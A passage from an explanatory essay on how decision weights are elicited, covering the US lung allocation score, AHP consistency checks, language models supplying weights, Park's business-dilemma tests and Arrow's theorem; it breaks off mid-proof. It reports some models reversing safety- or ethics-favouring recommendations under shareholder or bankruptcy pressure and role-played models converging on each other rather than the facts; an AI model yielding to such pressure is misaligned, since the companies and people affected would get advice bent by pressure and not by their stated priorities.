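Some members had tried to give urgency and survival equal weight, and others had aimed for 1.5 to 1, but the result was 2.2 to 1. Staff explained that AHP uses all the comparisons at once, according to OPTN's minutes of that meeting. Informal polls taken that week suggest how this could raise the ratio. Members preferred urgency to biological difficulty by 8 votes to 0, with 5 calling them equal, and biological difficulty to survival by 18 to 0, with 1 calling them equal.

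Suppose a member says that urgency and survival are equally important, that urgency is twice as important as biological difficulty, and that biological difficulty is three times as important as survival. These answers contradict one another, and AHP averages them using a geometric mean. Urgency gets the cube root of 1 × 1 × 2, or 1.26, and survival gets the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 0.69. Urgency ends up with 1.8 times the weight of survival, although the member called them equal when comparing them directly. This effect can't explain the whole group's result, because in the direct poll 9 members favoured urgency, 3 favoured survival and only 2 favoured neither. But a member who wanted equal weights could end up with unequal ones despite following the instructions carefully.

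The committee simulated several sets of weights before choosing one, rather than simply adopting its AHP weights. OPTN's minutes of 19 November 2020 list four sets to simulate, including one with 40% on proximity. After these runs and an optimisation study by MIT researchers, the committee simulated six more. Miller and Alcorn report that the chosen set cut simulated deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260, while another set, with urgency at twice the weight of survival, cut them to 231. The committee preferred to weight urgency and survival equally because this gave the best combined survival before and after transplant, and because most people in the public exercise had wanted equal weights.

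By then the committee had also replaced one-year survival with five-year survival, partly in response to the public's comments. The AHP weights for survival therefore applied to the old criterion. The simulations could forecast the effects of the new criterion, but counting a life saved on the waiting list the same as one saved after a transplant was still a value judgement.

### A five-point weight worth half a point

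Blood type got a weight of 5% in the new score, partly because the analysis of the old policy had also given it about 5%. The weight was supposed to help patients with type O, who can generally receive lungs only from type O donors. It helped them very little because of the scale it multiplied.

The committee measured blood type, height and antibodies by the share of donors that each rules out, and used one curve for all three. The formulas that HRSA gives for height and antibodies have the form

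(100^p − 1) / 99,

where p is the share of donors ruled out. A patient whose antibodies rule out 99.99% of donors gets almost the full five points. Type O rules out about half, so p is 0.5 and the curve gives 9% of the points, or about 0.45. No other blood type rules out more, so the five-point weight could never add more than half a point to anyone's total.

In the October 2020 polls, committee members voted 13 to 1 to put blood type on a separate scale from antibodies, and 9 to 4 for a shallower antibody curve. Four weeks later, the committee agreed to keep one scale for the first simulation and voted for the steep curve. The minutes list 19 committee members at the earlier meeting and 11 at the later one, so the reversal may be due as much to attendance as to members changing their minds. Staff warned at both meetings that a steep curve would reduce the priority for blood type, and in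 November the committee planned to correct the weight if the simulation revealed a problem.

The simulation predicted more transplants for type O patients, but their share fell after the score took effect in March 2023. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) attributes the error to the simulation, which let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types. That September, the network raised the points for type O from 0.4550 to 5.0000, for type B from 0.2439 to 2.2382 and for type A from 0.0455 to 0.3032. The weight was still 5%, but the advantage of type O over type AB, which gets no points, had grown elevenfold. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* reports an 11.6% rise in lung-only transplants for type O patients three months later.

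The change to placement efficiency that took effect in May 2026 altered a scale as well as a weight. Under the old distance formulas, a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under HRSA's new formulas, it gets 9 points less.

Suppose two candidates differ only in distance and in how long they would survive without a transplant. The candidate at 400 miles would survive the whole year. The candidate at 1,000 miles used to tie with the first if expected to live about 275 days without a transplant, but now ties only if expected to live about 102 days. A reader who saw only the weights would badly underestimate the change.

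The network made this change because hospitals and recovery organisations were bypassing the ranked list more often. That behaviour is weak evidence that professionals care more about distance than the 2020 answers implied, since people may bypass a list because of deadlines or poor coordination. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also points out that, for lungs, bypassing had returned to its earlier level by the time of the vote (ISHLT, 2026). OPTN (2025) records that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score then. The committee voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, for the chosen option only in case the board decided that it had to act. The emergency change expires after 12 months unless the board replaces it or makes it permanent.

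### Noise or construction

People's answers may be unstable because they have stable trade-offs but report them with random error, in which case the remedy is to ask more often. Or people may often have no trade-off rate in mind until somebody asks, and construct one from whatever the question makes prominent, a view the psychologist Paul Slovic defended in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). If so, asking the same question again may just reproduce the influence of its wording.

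Random error would shift answers in both directions, so it can't explain the experiments on ranges, splitting and choice, where answers shifted in one direction. The kidney studies are harder to interpret, because people might waver most on difficult cases for either of two reasons. The options could be so close in value that small errors changed the choice, or people could have no ready answer and make up a new one each time. The shifts in some participants' fitted models suggest more than random error, but they could reflect either real moral change or a new way of simplifying the task.

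The lung committee doesn't fit neatly into either account. Members who aimed for equal weights knew what they wanted, but the procedure turned their answers into unequal weights. Fixing this translation error requires neither more rounds of AHP nor a theory of preference. The member unsettled by the mileage figures is a better example of construction, since they seem to have formed a view of the trade-off only after seeing it in miles.

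The committee was much surer about which criteria mattered more than about how much more they mattered. In every round of polling, placement efficiency stayed near the bottom, and nobody put it ahead of access for children. But its weight fell by almost a third between September and October, and the committee then adopted a higher weight than in either round. It seems safer to treat people's order of priorities as a real preference, at least when the gaps are wide, and the exact ratios as provisional, even though a weighted sum depends on those ratios.

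The two explanations call for different changes to a system that stores one list of weights per person. If the problem is noise, the system should store the average of each person's answers and an estimate of its error. Suppose a flood board member's average weight on homes is 0.55, and a single answer typically misses it by 0.1 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, one answer will exceed 0.6 and put A first about 31% of the time. The average of 16 independent answers will do so about 2% of the time.

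If people form a preference while answering the question, averaging their answers can be meaningless. Suppose a member's answers to trade-off questions imply a weight of 0.5 on homes, and her choices between projects imply 0.7. The average is 0.6, the weight at which A and B tie, but she never said she was indifferent between them. The system should store both answers, along with the questions, the ranges and the date, then show her the conflict and ask which ranking she accepts. A faithful ranking depends on trade-offs that she accepts on reflection, so her first answer has no special authority. A later answer doesn't automatically have it either, because she may just be tired.

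### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to ask for less. People can often rank criteria more reliably than they can assign numbers, and an analyst can derive weights from the ranking. *Rank-order centroid* weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order. With n criteria, the one in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

The rank-order centroid method assigns weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two ranked criteria, and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to three. People must still rank the criteria by how much they value the swing from the worst to the best level on each one, or the weights won't reflect the ranges.

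Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, concluded that a method using centroid weights performs about 98% as well as one that elicits full swing weights. The flood list shows why the loss is usually small. If a member says only that homes matter more, the centroid weights put A first by 72.5 to 65. A is the right choice for any weight on homes above 0.6, which covers four fifths of the range from 0.5 to 1. If her considered weight is 0.55, B is the better choice, but only by 69 to 66.5, so choosing A loses her 2.5 points.

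Rank-order weights work badly when two criteria are nearly tied for first place. In September 2020, the lung committee ranked urgency first and access for children second. In October it reversed them. With six criteria, first place gets 41% of the weight and second place 24%, so urgency would have dropped from 41% to 24%. The committee's AHP weight for urgency rose slightly, from 27.7% to 29%. Placement efficiency, ranked last in September, would have received less than 3%. Rankings are easier to give than numbers, but a small change of mind can change the weights more.

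Repeated elicitation reduces random error and can reveal which answers are unsettled, but it doesn't correct a bias that every round shares. If an analyst asked the flood board ten times to weight fish, birds and plants separately, the total weight on habitat would be precise but still too high. To detect the bias, the analyst has to change the form of the question, for example by asking some members to weight habitat as a whole and others to weight its parts.

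Converting the weights back into trade-offs is more demanding, because people have to accept or reject the consequences of their answers. The lung committee's experience suggests that this isn't enough on its own. Seeing the rates in miles made members uneasy, but when they returned to the 1 to 9 scale, the weight on distance moved further from what several of them seemed to want. Letting them adjust the mileage rates and calculating the weights from those would have been more direct.

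Analysts can also show people how proposed weights affect particular cases. The network built an interactive tool that let members change the weights and see how sample candidates moved up or down the list. When some members viewed the AHP results in this tool in 2020, they worried that blood type had too little influence. The committee relied on the simulation to settle the question, but its results wrongly suggested there was no problem, and the correction for type O patients did not come until September 2023.

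## Weights and priorities supplied by language models

A language model can supply a set of weights in seconds, whereas the lung committee spent months on its own. An analyst can also ask the model the same question twenty times, or ask it to answer as a patient, a doctor or a flood engineer. But committee members can object when they see what their weights imply. When a model supplies the weights, there may be nobody who agreed to the trade-offs they imply, and nobody will object unless the analyst shows those trade-offs to the people the weights are supposed to represent.

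### Models inside the analytic hierarchy process

AHP breaks a decision into many small questions, which makes it easy to delegate to a language model. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the whole hierarchy from a stack of documents. Software groups paragraphs with similar meanings into a tree, and a language model names each branch as a criterion and rejects any criterion that doesn't fit the one above it. Several copies of the model, prompted as different experts, then compare the criteria in pairs, and the software combines their answers with a geometric mean. Another copy acts as leader and can add constraints, such as requiring safety to count at least three times as much as cost.

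Wu and colleagues tested Doc2AHP on six tasks, such as choosing the best family hotel from 20 candidates. They measured how well the top five options in each ranking matched known quality levels, with 1 as a perfect match. Doc2AHP beat two other ways of running AHP with a language model on five of the six tasks, though often narrowly. On drama films it scored 0.854, compared with 0.830 and 0.777 for the others.

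*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov et al., 2026) applies AHP to models that judge which of two answers to a question is better. Its fuzzy version turns each comparison of criteria into a range, which is narrower when the model reports more confidence. On a benchmark that supplies the right verdicts, this raised the accuracy of a fairly small judge, gpt-oss-20b, from 69.8% to 75.4%. The best judge tested, a version of Qwen3.5, did not improve, reaching 87.4% when it scored the answers directly and between 85.5% and 87.2% with the structured methods.

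Both tests have correct answers, and a model can find a correct answer using criteria that people wouldn't have chosen. Han and colleagues had another model judge which version of AHP produced legal criteria closest to those of law students. With GPT-4o-mini, a version that took the AHP steps one at a time came closest on 40 of 75 questions, compared with 13 for a single prompt containing all the steps. Yet the single prompt matched the students' decisions more often, 80% of the time compared with 61% for the step-by-step version. Good results on legal questions or hotels are therefore weak evidence that a model's criteria would suit the flood board.

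### Consistent weights that nobody holds

Without correct answers, developers often fall back on AHP's own safeguard, the consistency ratio. For n criteria it is

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons and RI is the typical value of the bracketed part for random answers, 0.58 for three criteria. If the answers agree perfectly, λ equals n and the ratio is 0. Contradictions make it larger, and analysts usually accept anything below 0.10.

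Suppose the flood board adds cost as a third criterion. A member thinks homes matter moderately more than habitat, and both matter moderately more than cost. Each of these three comparisons is a 3 on AHP's scale. Two language models also fill in the comparisons, with opposite priorities.

| Source of the answers | Homes against habitat | Habitat against cost | Homes against cost | Weights on homes, habitat and cost | Consistency ratio |
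|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.12 |
| First model | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0 |
| Second model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 | 0 |

The board member fails the check and both models pass it perfectly. Anyone can get a consistency ratio of 0 by choosing arbitrary weights and filling in each comparison with the ratio of the two corresponding weights. The check therefore shows only that the answers fit some set of weights, not that anybody accepts those weights. With only two criteria, as on the original flood list, every answer passes because there is a single comparison and nothing for it to contradict.

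Software can also create consistency after the model has answered. Doc2AHP's last step finds the consistent weights closest to the combined comparisons, subject to the leader's constraints. The small model Llama-3.1-8B passed the check every time with this step, while a single copy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 passed 88.6% of the time without it. A rival method, in which copies of a model debate the answers, passed every time with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and never with the 8-billion one. Wu and colleagues describe their optimiser as a gatekeeper that works however weak the model is. For the same reason, a pass is almost no guide to the model's original answers.

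The same step would repair the board member's answers. Without a leader's constraints, and after rounding to the AHP scale, her three 3s would become 2, 2 and 4. The new answers would pass the consistency check with a ratio of 0, although she gave none of them.

He and colleagues set a looser limit of 0.15. When comparisons fail, their software adjusts some of them, and if that isn't enough, the model produces new ones. They also treat consistency as a sign of reliability. In their combined method, the AHP score has a weight of e^(−7 × CR) in the final score, and direct scoring has the rest. The AHP score would therefore get all of the weight when the ratio is 0, and about 44% for answers like the board member's. This may be reasonable for judging answers to questions with known solutions, where He and colleagues could check that the combined method improved accuracy. But for a flood board,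 it would give the second model's reversed priorities more influence than the member's own.

Researchers rarely make such repairs to people's judgements. Han and colleagues collected 20 sets of AHP judgements from pairs of law students and discarded 12 as invalid or inconsistent. If researchers discard people's inconsistent judgements but repair those of models, the models will look more coherent than they are.

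Consistency still has some use. A badly contradictory table doesn't determine any weights, and on one hotel task Doc2AHP's score fell from 0.993 to 0.977 without the optimiser. An analyst can reasonably treat a failed consistency check as a reason to ask again, as long as they don't treat a pass as evidence about anyone's values.

### Models that play the stakeholders

When a model is asked to speak for a particular group, the weights it supplies seem to be that group's. Boresta and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that runs on a local computer. In their clinic experiment, the role descriptions emphasised patients' waiting time for the intake desk, overtime for the provider and the provider's idle time for the scheduler.

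The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic session and altered them to show longer waits or more overtime. Another version contained no description. Each role rated the three criteria from 1 to 9 twenty times in each case, for 2,400 responses.

These first ratings looked sensible. When the description showed longer waits, all three roles rated waiting time 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. When it showed more overtime and a later hour, they rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. As intended, each role also gave its own criterion more weight than the other two roles did on average, by 2 to 14 percentage points across all 12 combinations of role and condition.

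The roles then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's ratings, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. As a comparison without a language model, the researchers moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's mean in every round. In the table, a difference is clear if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Stage | Role clearly favours its own criterion | No clear difference | Role clearly gives its own criterion less weight than the others do |
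|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the arithmetic. Moving every rating the same fraction of the way to the mean brings the ratings together but can't change their order, so this result isn't evidence that averaging is a good way to settle disagreements. The middle rows are more informative. Several details make genuine persuasion an unlikely explanation here, although people who deliberate do change their minds, and a provider might come to care more about waiting after hearing from patients.

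The prompts told each role to remain faithful to its perspective and "not move merely to create consensus". The exchanges didn't reliably produce consensus, and in the high-overtime condition the spread between the roles' weights roughly doubled. The roles also became less responsive to changes at the clinic. Their average response to longer waits fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 after the roles exchanged ratings and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. They reacted mostly to one another, and much less to the condition the researchers had changed. In the last two rounds of argument, 96% of valid responses cited another role's argument. In the condition with longer waits, only 9% of valid responses listed the average waiting time among the facts they had used.

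Deliberation also changed the decision. Boresta and colleagues used the weights to schedule seven patients in a five-hour session. Under balanced conditions, the average of the first weights produced a schedule with 86 minutes of total waiting and no idle time or overtime. After either kind of deliberation, the average weights produced one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Plain averaging left the original schedule in place. A manager who saw only the final weights could not tell that a conversation between copies of one model had changed the schedule.

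Even the first ratings aren't trade-offs, because the models were asked to rate importance without being told the scales. The researchers divided waiting time by 120 minutes and the other two criteria by 60. After argument in the high-overtime condition, the average weights were 0.405 on waiting, 0.178 on idle time and 0.418 on overtime. On those scales, a minute of overtime counts as much as about two minutes of waiting, and the top-ranked schedule has 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. If the researchers had divided waiting time by 60 as well, a minute of waiting would have counted about as much as a minute of overtime, and the schedule with only 23 minutes of waiting would have ranked first. Boresta and colleagues acknowledge that using the ratings as weights is an assumption of the experiment. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this mistake, and having a model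 supply the ratings instead of a person doesn't correct it.

### Choices that follow the order of the options

Researchers can infer a model's weights from its choices instead of asking it how important each criterion is in the abstract. In their second experiment, Boresta and colleagues gave two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, pairs of plans for a hospital emergency department. The 11 plans came from an earlier simulation, and none dominated another. Opening a minor injuries unit for more hours a week cut the average wait. The researchers prompted each model to choose as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, and showed it every pair in both orders.

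They then fitted a formula for the log-odds of choosing the plan with the shorter wait:

θ_w × (waiting time saved) − θ_c × (extra opening hours) + γz,

where z is 1 if that plan comes first and −1 if it comes second, and both differences are on normalised scales. The weight on waiting time is θ_w / (θ_w + θ_c), and γ measures the position effect. To find out whether the models were trading off the outcomes at all, the researchers compared this formula with one that used only z. They tested both on 31 pairs that they had left out of the fitting. A few extra pairs contained a dominated plan.

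| Model and role | Same choice in both orders | Dominated plan rejected | Fitted weight on waiting, with 95% interval | Outcomes clearly improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 26% | 7 of 10 | 0.70 (0 to 1) | No |
| 9B, physician | 19% | 9 of 10 | 1.00 (0 to 1) | No |
| 9B, operations | 23% | 8 of 10 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1) | No |
| 27B, patient | 35% | 10 of 10 | 0.75 (0.71 to 1) | Yes |
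| 27B, physician | 29% | 10 of 10 | 0.72 (0.67 to 1) | No |
| 27B, operations | 61% | 10 of 10 | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) | Yes |

The 9B model chose the first plan 85 to 90% of the time, and adding waiting times and opening hours to a predictor based on plan order didn't change any of its predictions. Every dominated plan the model chose was listed first. The 27B model never chose a dominated plan, but it chose the first plan in 69 to 82% of the real trade-offs.

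Repeating the questions in the same order would have missed most of this. When the researchers showed a pair again in the same order, the models made the same choice 75 to 90% of the time. An analyst who never reversed the order could mistake a consistent tendency to pick the first plan for fairly stable preferences.

A fitted weight can also look reasonable when there is little evidence for it. The 27B physician's weight of 0.72 lies between those of the other two roles, and that role always rejected dominated plans, but the outcomes didn't clearly help to predict its choices. In the best case, the operations role, the weight of 0.64 implies that cutting the average wait by one minute is worth about 7.5 extra opening hours a week. The interval around that weight corresponds to about 6 to 17 hours, a wide range for a hospital that has to staff the unit.

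### What uncertain weights do to a decision

Boresta and colleagues then compared two ways of using the weights. One averages them. The other, robust optimisation, considers a range of plausible weights and picks the option whose worst score within that range is best. The two methods selected different schedules in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and different emergency plans in 5 of 6.

For the 27B patient role, the average weight selected a plan with 74 opening hours a week, while the robust method selected one with 56 hours and about one more minute of waiting. For the operations role, the selected plan depended on how the weight was calculated. The weight fitted to the role's choices was 0.645, and the average over simulated repetitions was 0.662. The best plan changes at 0.658, so the two weights select different plans, which are eight hours a week apart but have almost the same overall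 score.

These disagreements show that the uncertainty affects the decision, but the robust method can't make up for missing information. For the 9B patient and physician roles, the range of plausible weights ran from 0 to 1. The robust method therefore chose the same plan for both, and would choose it for any role whose choices revealed nothing about the trade-off. A user could easily mistake that plan for a cautious compromise between a patient's and a physician's values.

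Results from small, locally run models may not carry over to stronger ones. Boresta and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the emergency department experiment, and the 27B model did better than the 9B model on several measures. In the triage study, some leading models followed a stated trade-off closely, but GPT-6 Luna was still sensitive to the order of the options. The size of these effects in a stronger model has to be measured, which can be done with the methods used in the Qwen experiments.

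### Priorities set by training

A model with stable priorities may have acquired them in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, vendors usually train it further to follow instructions and to favour values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asks how much this training limits a company that wants different trade-offs. The company can rewrite its prompts, but with a commercial model it usually can't undo the vendor's training. The "behavioural feasible set" is Park's term for the range of recommendations the company can still obtain.

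Suppose a model recommends option B with probability p₀ when the prompt is neutral. Park measures how far a new prompt moves the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To bring the probability of B down to one half, a prompt must move the model by at least

κ = ½ ln[1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))].

This threshold is 0.51 nats when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The formula gives the distance to a reversal but not how far a model can move, which Park treats as a hidden limit that varies with the situation.

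Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests find food contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. Option A continues production and monitors the levels, and option B halts production to find the source. In every dilemma, option B followed the values that vendors say they train for. Park asked each model for a one-letter answer 50 times with a neutral prompt, and 50 times with each of three added pressures: shareholders demanding profits, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. A reversal means that a model favoured B with the neutral prompt but chose A most of the time under pressure.

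| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure | Average share choosing B under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 98% |

The two Llama models are the most useful comparison because they differ only in the further training. Park concludes that this training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. In the dilemmas that counted, the base model chose B only 58% of the time before any pressure, so a small push was enough to change its recommendation. In nine of the ten dilemmas, B's share started between 50% and 62%, and with 50 answers per dilemma, chance alone typically moves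 that share by about 7 points.

Pressure cut the base model's average from 58% to 43%, and the tuned model's from 92% to 82%. Both changes are about 0.05 nats on Park's measure of distance. Individual dilemmas differed widely, but the averages suggest that training mainly moved the starting point far from one half, and that the tuned model still responded to pressure about as much as before. Park also finds that the starting point predicts which of the tuned model's recommendations will reverse. The recommendation reversed under at least one pressure in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats, and in none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat.

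The experiment can't establish Park's claim that better prompting won't solve this problem. The added prompts are only a sentence or two long and describe pressure without stating the company's trade-off. Instructions that give an explicit exchange rate, like the ones in the triage study, might have a larger effect. Even the short prompts sometimes changed GPT-5-mini's choices substantially. When asked whether to make a non-essential form field optional, it chose the optional field every time under shareholder pressure and never under competitive pressure. The prompts also always listed option B second, so the experiment can't separate a preference for its content from an effect of its position or label.

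### When should a recommendation resist pressure?

Vendors intend some of this rigidity, and many users would want it too. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never reversed on physical safety or honesty. A food company may well prefer an aid whose advice about rising contamination doesn't depend on how strongly shareholders demand profits. Their demand doesn't change the contamination and may not change how much the company cares about it, so a faithful ranking could well stay the same. Park recognises this tension and notes that tightening a model against harmful advice also narrows the legitimate advice it can give.

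One dilemma that leaves more room for reasonable disagreement concerns a supplier whose working conditions are legal but below the company's own standards. With a neutral prompt, both commercial models always recommended paying more for a better supplier. When the company faced bankruptcy, GPT-5-mini never recommended the switch and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did. Imminent bankruptcy is relevant, and a careful board could decide either way. Two companies with the same priorities, facts and prompts would get opposite advice because they had bought different models, and neither would find the reason in a list of weights.

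GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are among the smaller models from their vendors, and Llama-3.1-8B is smaller still, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger systems. Park also left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas. The rates describe how these models respond to three prompts, and each new model version needs its own test.

### From stakeholder rankings to weights

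Park's second experiment tested whose interests the two Llama models put first. Park gave them eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, with a request from each of five groups: shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability advocates. Each model ranked the groups 50 times per decision, this time with the groups presented in random order.

The base model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. For the tuned version, those figures were 28% and 42%. Shareholders' average place fell from 1.8 to 3.0, and customers' rose from 2.9 to 1.9. A company that replaced one version with the other would change the default order of its stakeholders without anyone deciding to. Neither version is a neutral starting point, since the base model's order presumably reflects its training text.

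Park then converted the rankings to weights with Borda points, which give five points for first place, four for second and so on down to one. Dividing by the total of 15 always gives the first-place group a weight of 0.33 and the last-place group 0.07. A model that would sacrifice every other group for shareholders therefore gets the same weights as one that only slightly prefers shareholders, if both rank the groups in the same order. The rank-order centroid method described in the previous section is no better justified, and it would give first place 0.46 and last place 0.04 from the same ranking.

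The conversion affects one of Park's conclusions, that training changed which group came first but left the weights about as unequal as before. Park measures inequality by adding up the distances of the average weights from 0.2, which gives 0.316 for the base model and 0.300 for the tuned one. But each ranking produces the same five weights in some order, with a total distance of exactly 0.4. The totals for the average weights are lower only because the order varies between runs. The measure therefore reflects how consistently a model repeats its ranking, not how unequal its priorities are. The change in the order of the groups is a more secure finding because it doesn't depend on the conversion.

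### Comparing stated and revealed weights

A model's ratings can imply different weights from its choices, as a person's can. Boresta and colleagues' two experiments can't measure this difference because they used different models and different decisions. *Mind the Gap* comes closer to measuring it, and reports that giving a model its own ranking of values rarely brought the model's choices nearer to that ranking.

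One alternative is to supply the values from outside and test only whether the model applies them. Mainali and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and GPT-5, telling them how much risk an insurance customer would tolerate. For each question, they prompted the model five times as that customer and five times as customers with other risk tolerances, using the second set as negative examples. The language models matched the target customers about as well as the program that reasons from stored cases, though that program did slightly better for the customer with moderate risk tolerance. Part of the answer key still came from a model, because the original data had only four combinations of labels and a neural network turned them into a risk tolerance for every possible choice of plan.

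The flood board could compare stated and revealed weights. Suppose a model rates homes 8 and habitat 6. On the original scales, its weight on homes is 0.57, so project B should beat A by 68.6 to 67.1. The analyst then asks the same model to choose between A and B, once in each order. If it picks A both times, its choices imply a weight above 0.6, which contradicts its ratings. If it picks whichever project comes first, A and B each win once. That looks like indifference, which would imply a weight of exactly 0.6, but the choices depend only on order and reveal no trade-off. Adding project C, which A dominates, would help distinguish indifference from order bias, because a model that picks whichever project comes first will sometimes choose C.

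If the model picks B in both orders and never picks C, its ratings and choices are consistent. The board can then convert the weight into a trade-off rate of 7.5 homes for one habitat point and ask its members whether they would accept it.

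## Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

Many board members would struggle to say whether 7.5 homes is a fair exchange for one habitat point. The lung committee was also surer about the order of its priorities than about the ratios between them. An aid could try to avoid exchange rates by ranking the projects on each criterion and combining these rankings, as an election combines ballots. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of modest-looking conditions. Arrow had voters in mind, but his proof uses only their rankings, so it also holds when each ranking comes from a criterion.

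### Majorities of criteria

The simplest method is *pairwise majority*, which puts one option above another if it is better on more of the criteria. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied it to published results for language models on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for three models in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Answer length in bytes (lower is better) |
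|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats another on two of the three criteria, so majority rule produces a cycle and gives no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

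Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three models and three of the six metrics, which for 22 models means up to 30,800 combinations per subject. Because a single cycle was enough for a subject to be counted, the result doesn't show how often a user would run into one.

Giving the metrics unequal weights doesn't remove the problem. If accuracy counts double, GPT-4 still beats Qwen1.5 and Qwen1.5 still beats GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 now ties with GPT-4, so there is still no consistent ranking. If accuracy counts triple, it alone determines the ranking.

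The *Borda count*, which adds up points for an option's place in every ranking, can't produce a circle because its totals are numbers, but adding an option can change the order of the others. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length, which gives the same order as Borda points, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models swapped places. In world history, the added model, Llama-2, was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude-3-Opus, which therefore lost a place on time and fell from third overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. A subject counts towards the 44 if any of its 105 pairs of models swapped, so some of the other swaps may have been less important.

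### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow asked whether any method could avoid both kinds of failure. In his framework, a rule takes one ranking from each voter, with ties allowed, and returns an overall ranking. The table restates the conditions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with criteria in place of voters.

| Condition | Requirement | Meaning for a decision aid |
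|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings | The aid assumes nothing about how the criteria are related |
| Social ordering | The result compares every two options, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z | The aid always produces a ranked list, perhaps with ties, and never a circle |
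| Weak Pareto | If x is strictly above y on every criterion, x is strictly above y overall | An option that is worse on everything ranks lower |
| Non-dictatorship | No criterion is such that, for every pair of options and every combination of rankings, an option strictly above another on that criterion is strictly above it overall | No single criterion always overrides the rest |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If two combinations of rankings agree, criterion by criterion, on how x and y compare, the overall rankings agree on x and y too | The aid compares two options using only their order on each criterion |

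Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and a finite number of criteria, no rule satisfies all five conditions. With only two options and at least two criteria, pairwise majority satisfies them all.

A "dictator" criterion is less outrageous than a human dictator. Suppose the flood board ranks projects by homes protected and looks at habitat only to break ties. The number of homes protected is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though habitat can still affect the result. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a debate among philosophers about criteria for choosing scientific theories. Marcel Weber was willing to let fruitfulness be a dictator, while Samir Okasha considered giving accuracy that role and decided against it. The flood board would probably decide against a dictator too, since it would have to accept the loss of an entire habitat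 to protect one more home.

A dictator in this technical sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a committee member called Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side and so meets the definition of a dictator. A redundant criterion can also be a dictator. If the flood board's criteria were houses protected, residents protected and habitat, and the first two always ranked the options in the same order, each would be a dictator under majority rule. The board would have a consistent ranking in which habitat mattered only for breaking ties.

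### Why the conditions collide

A common proof shows that if a rule satisfies the other four conditions, a single criterion has the power to settle comparisons. A set of criteria is *decisive* for x over y if x ranks above y overall whenever x is above y on every criterion in the set and below y on every other criterion. By weak Pareto, the set of all criteria is decisive for every pair.

The proof first shows that a set of criteria that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for all pairs. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls this the contagion lemma. Suppose a set is decisive for x over y, and every criterion in it ranks four options w, x, y, z from best to worst. Suppose also that every other criterion ranks w and y above x, and y above z, but may rank w and z in either order.

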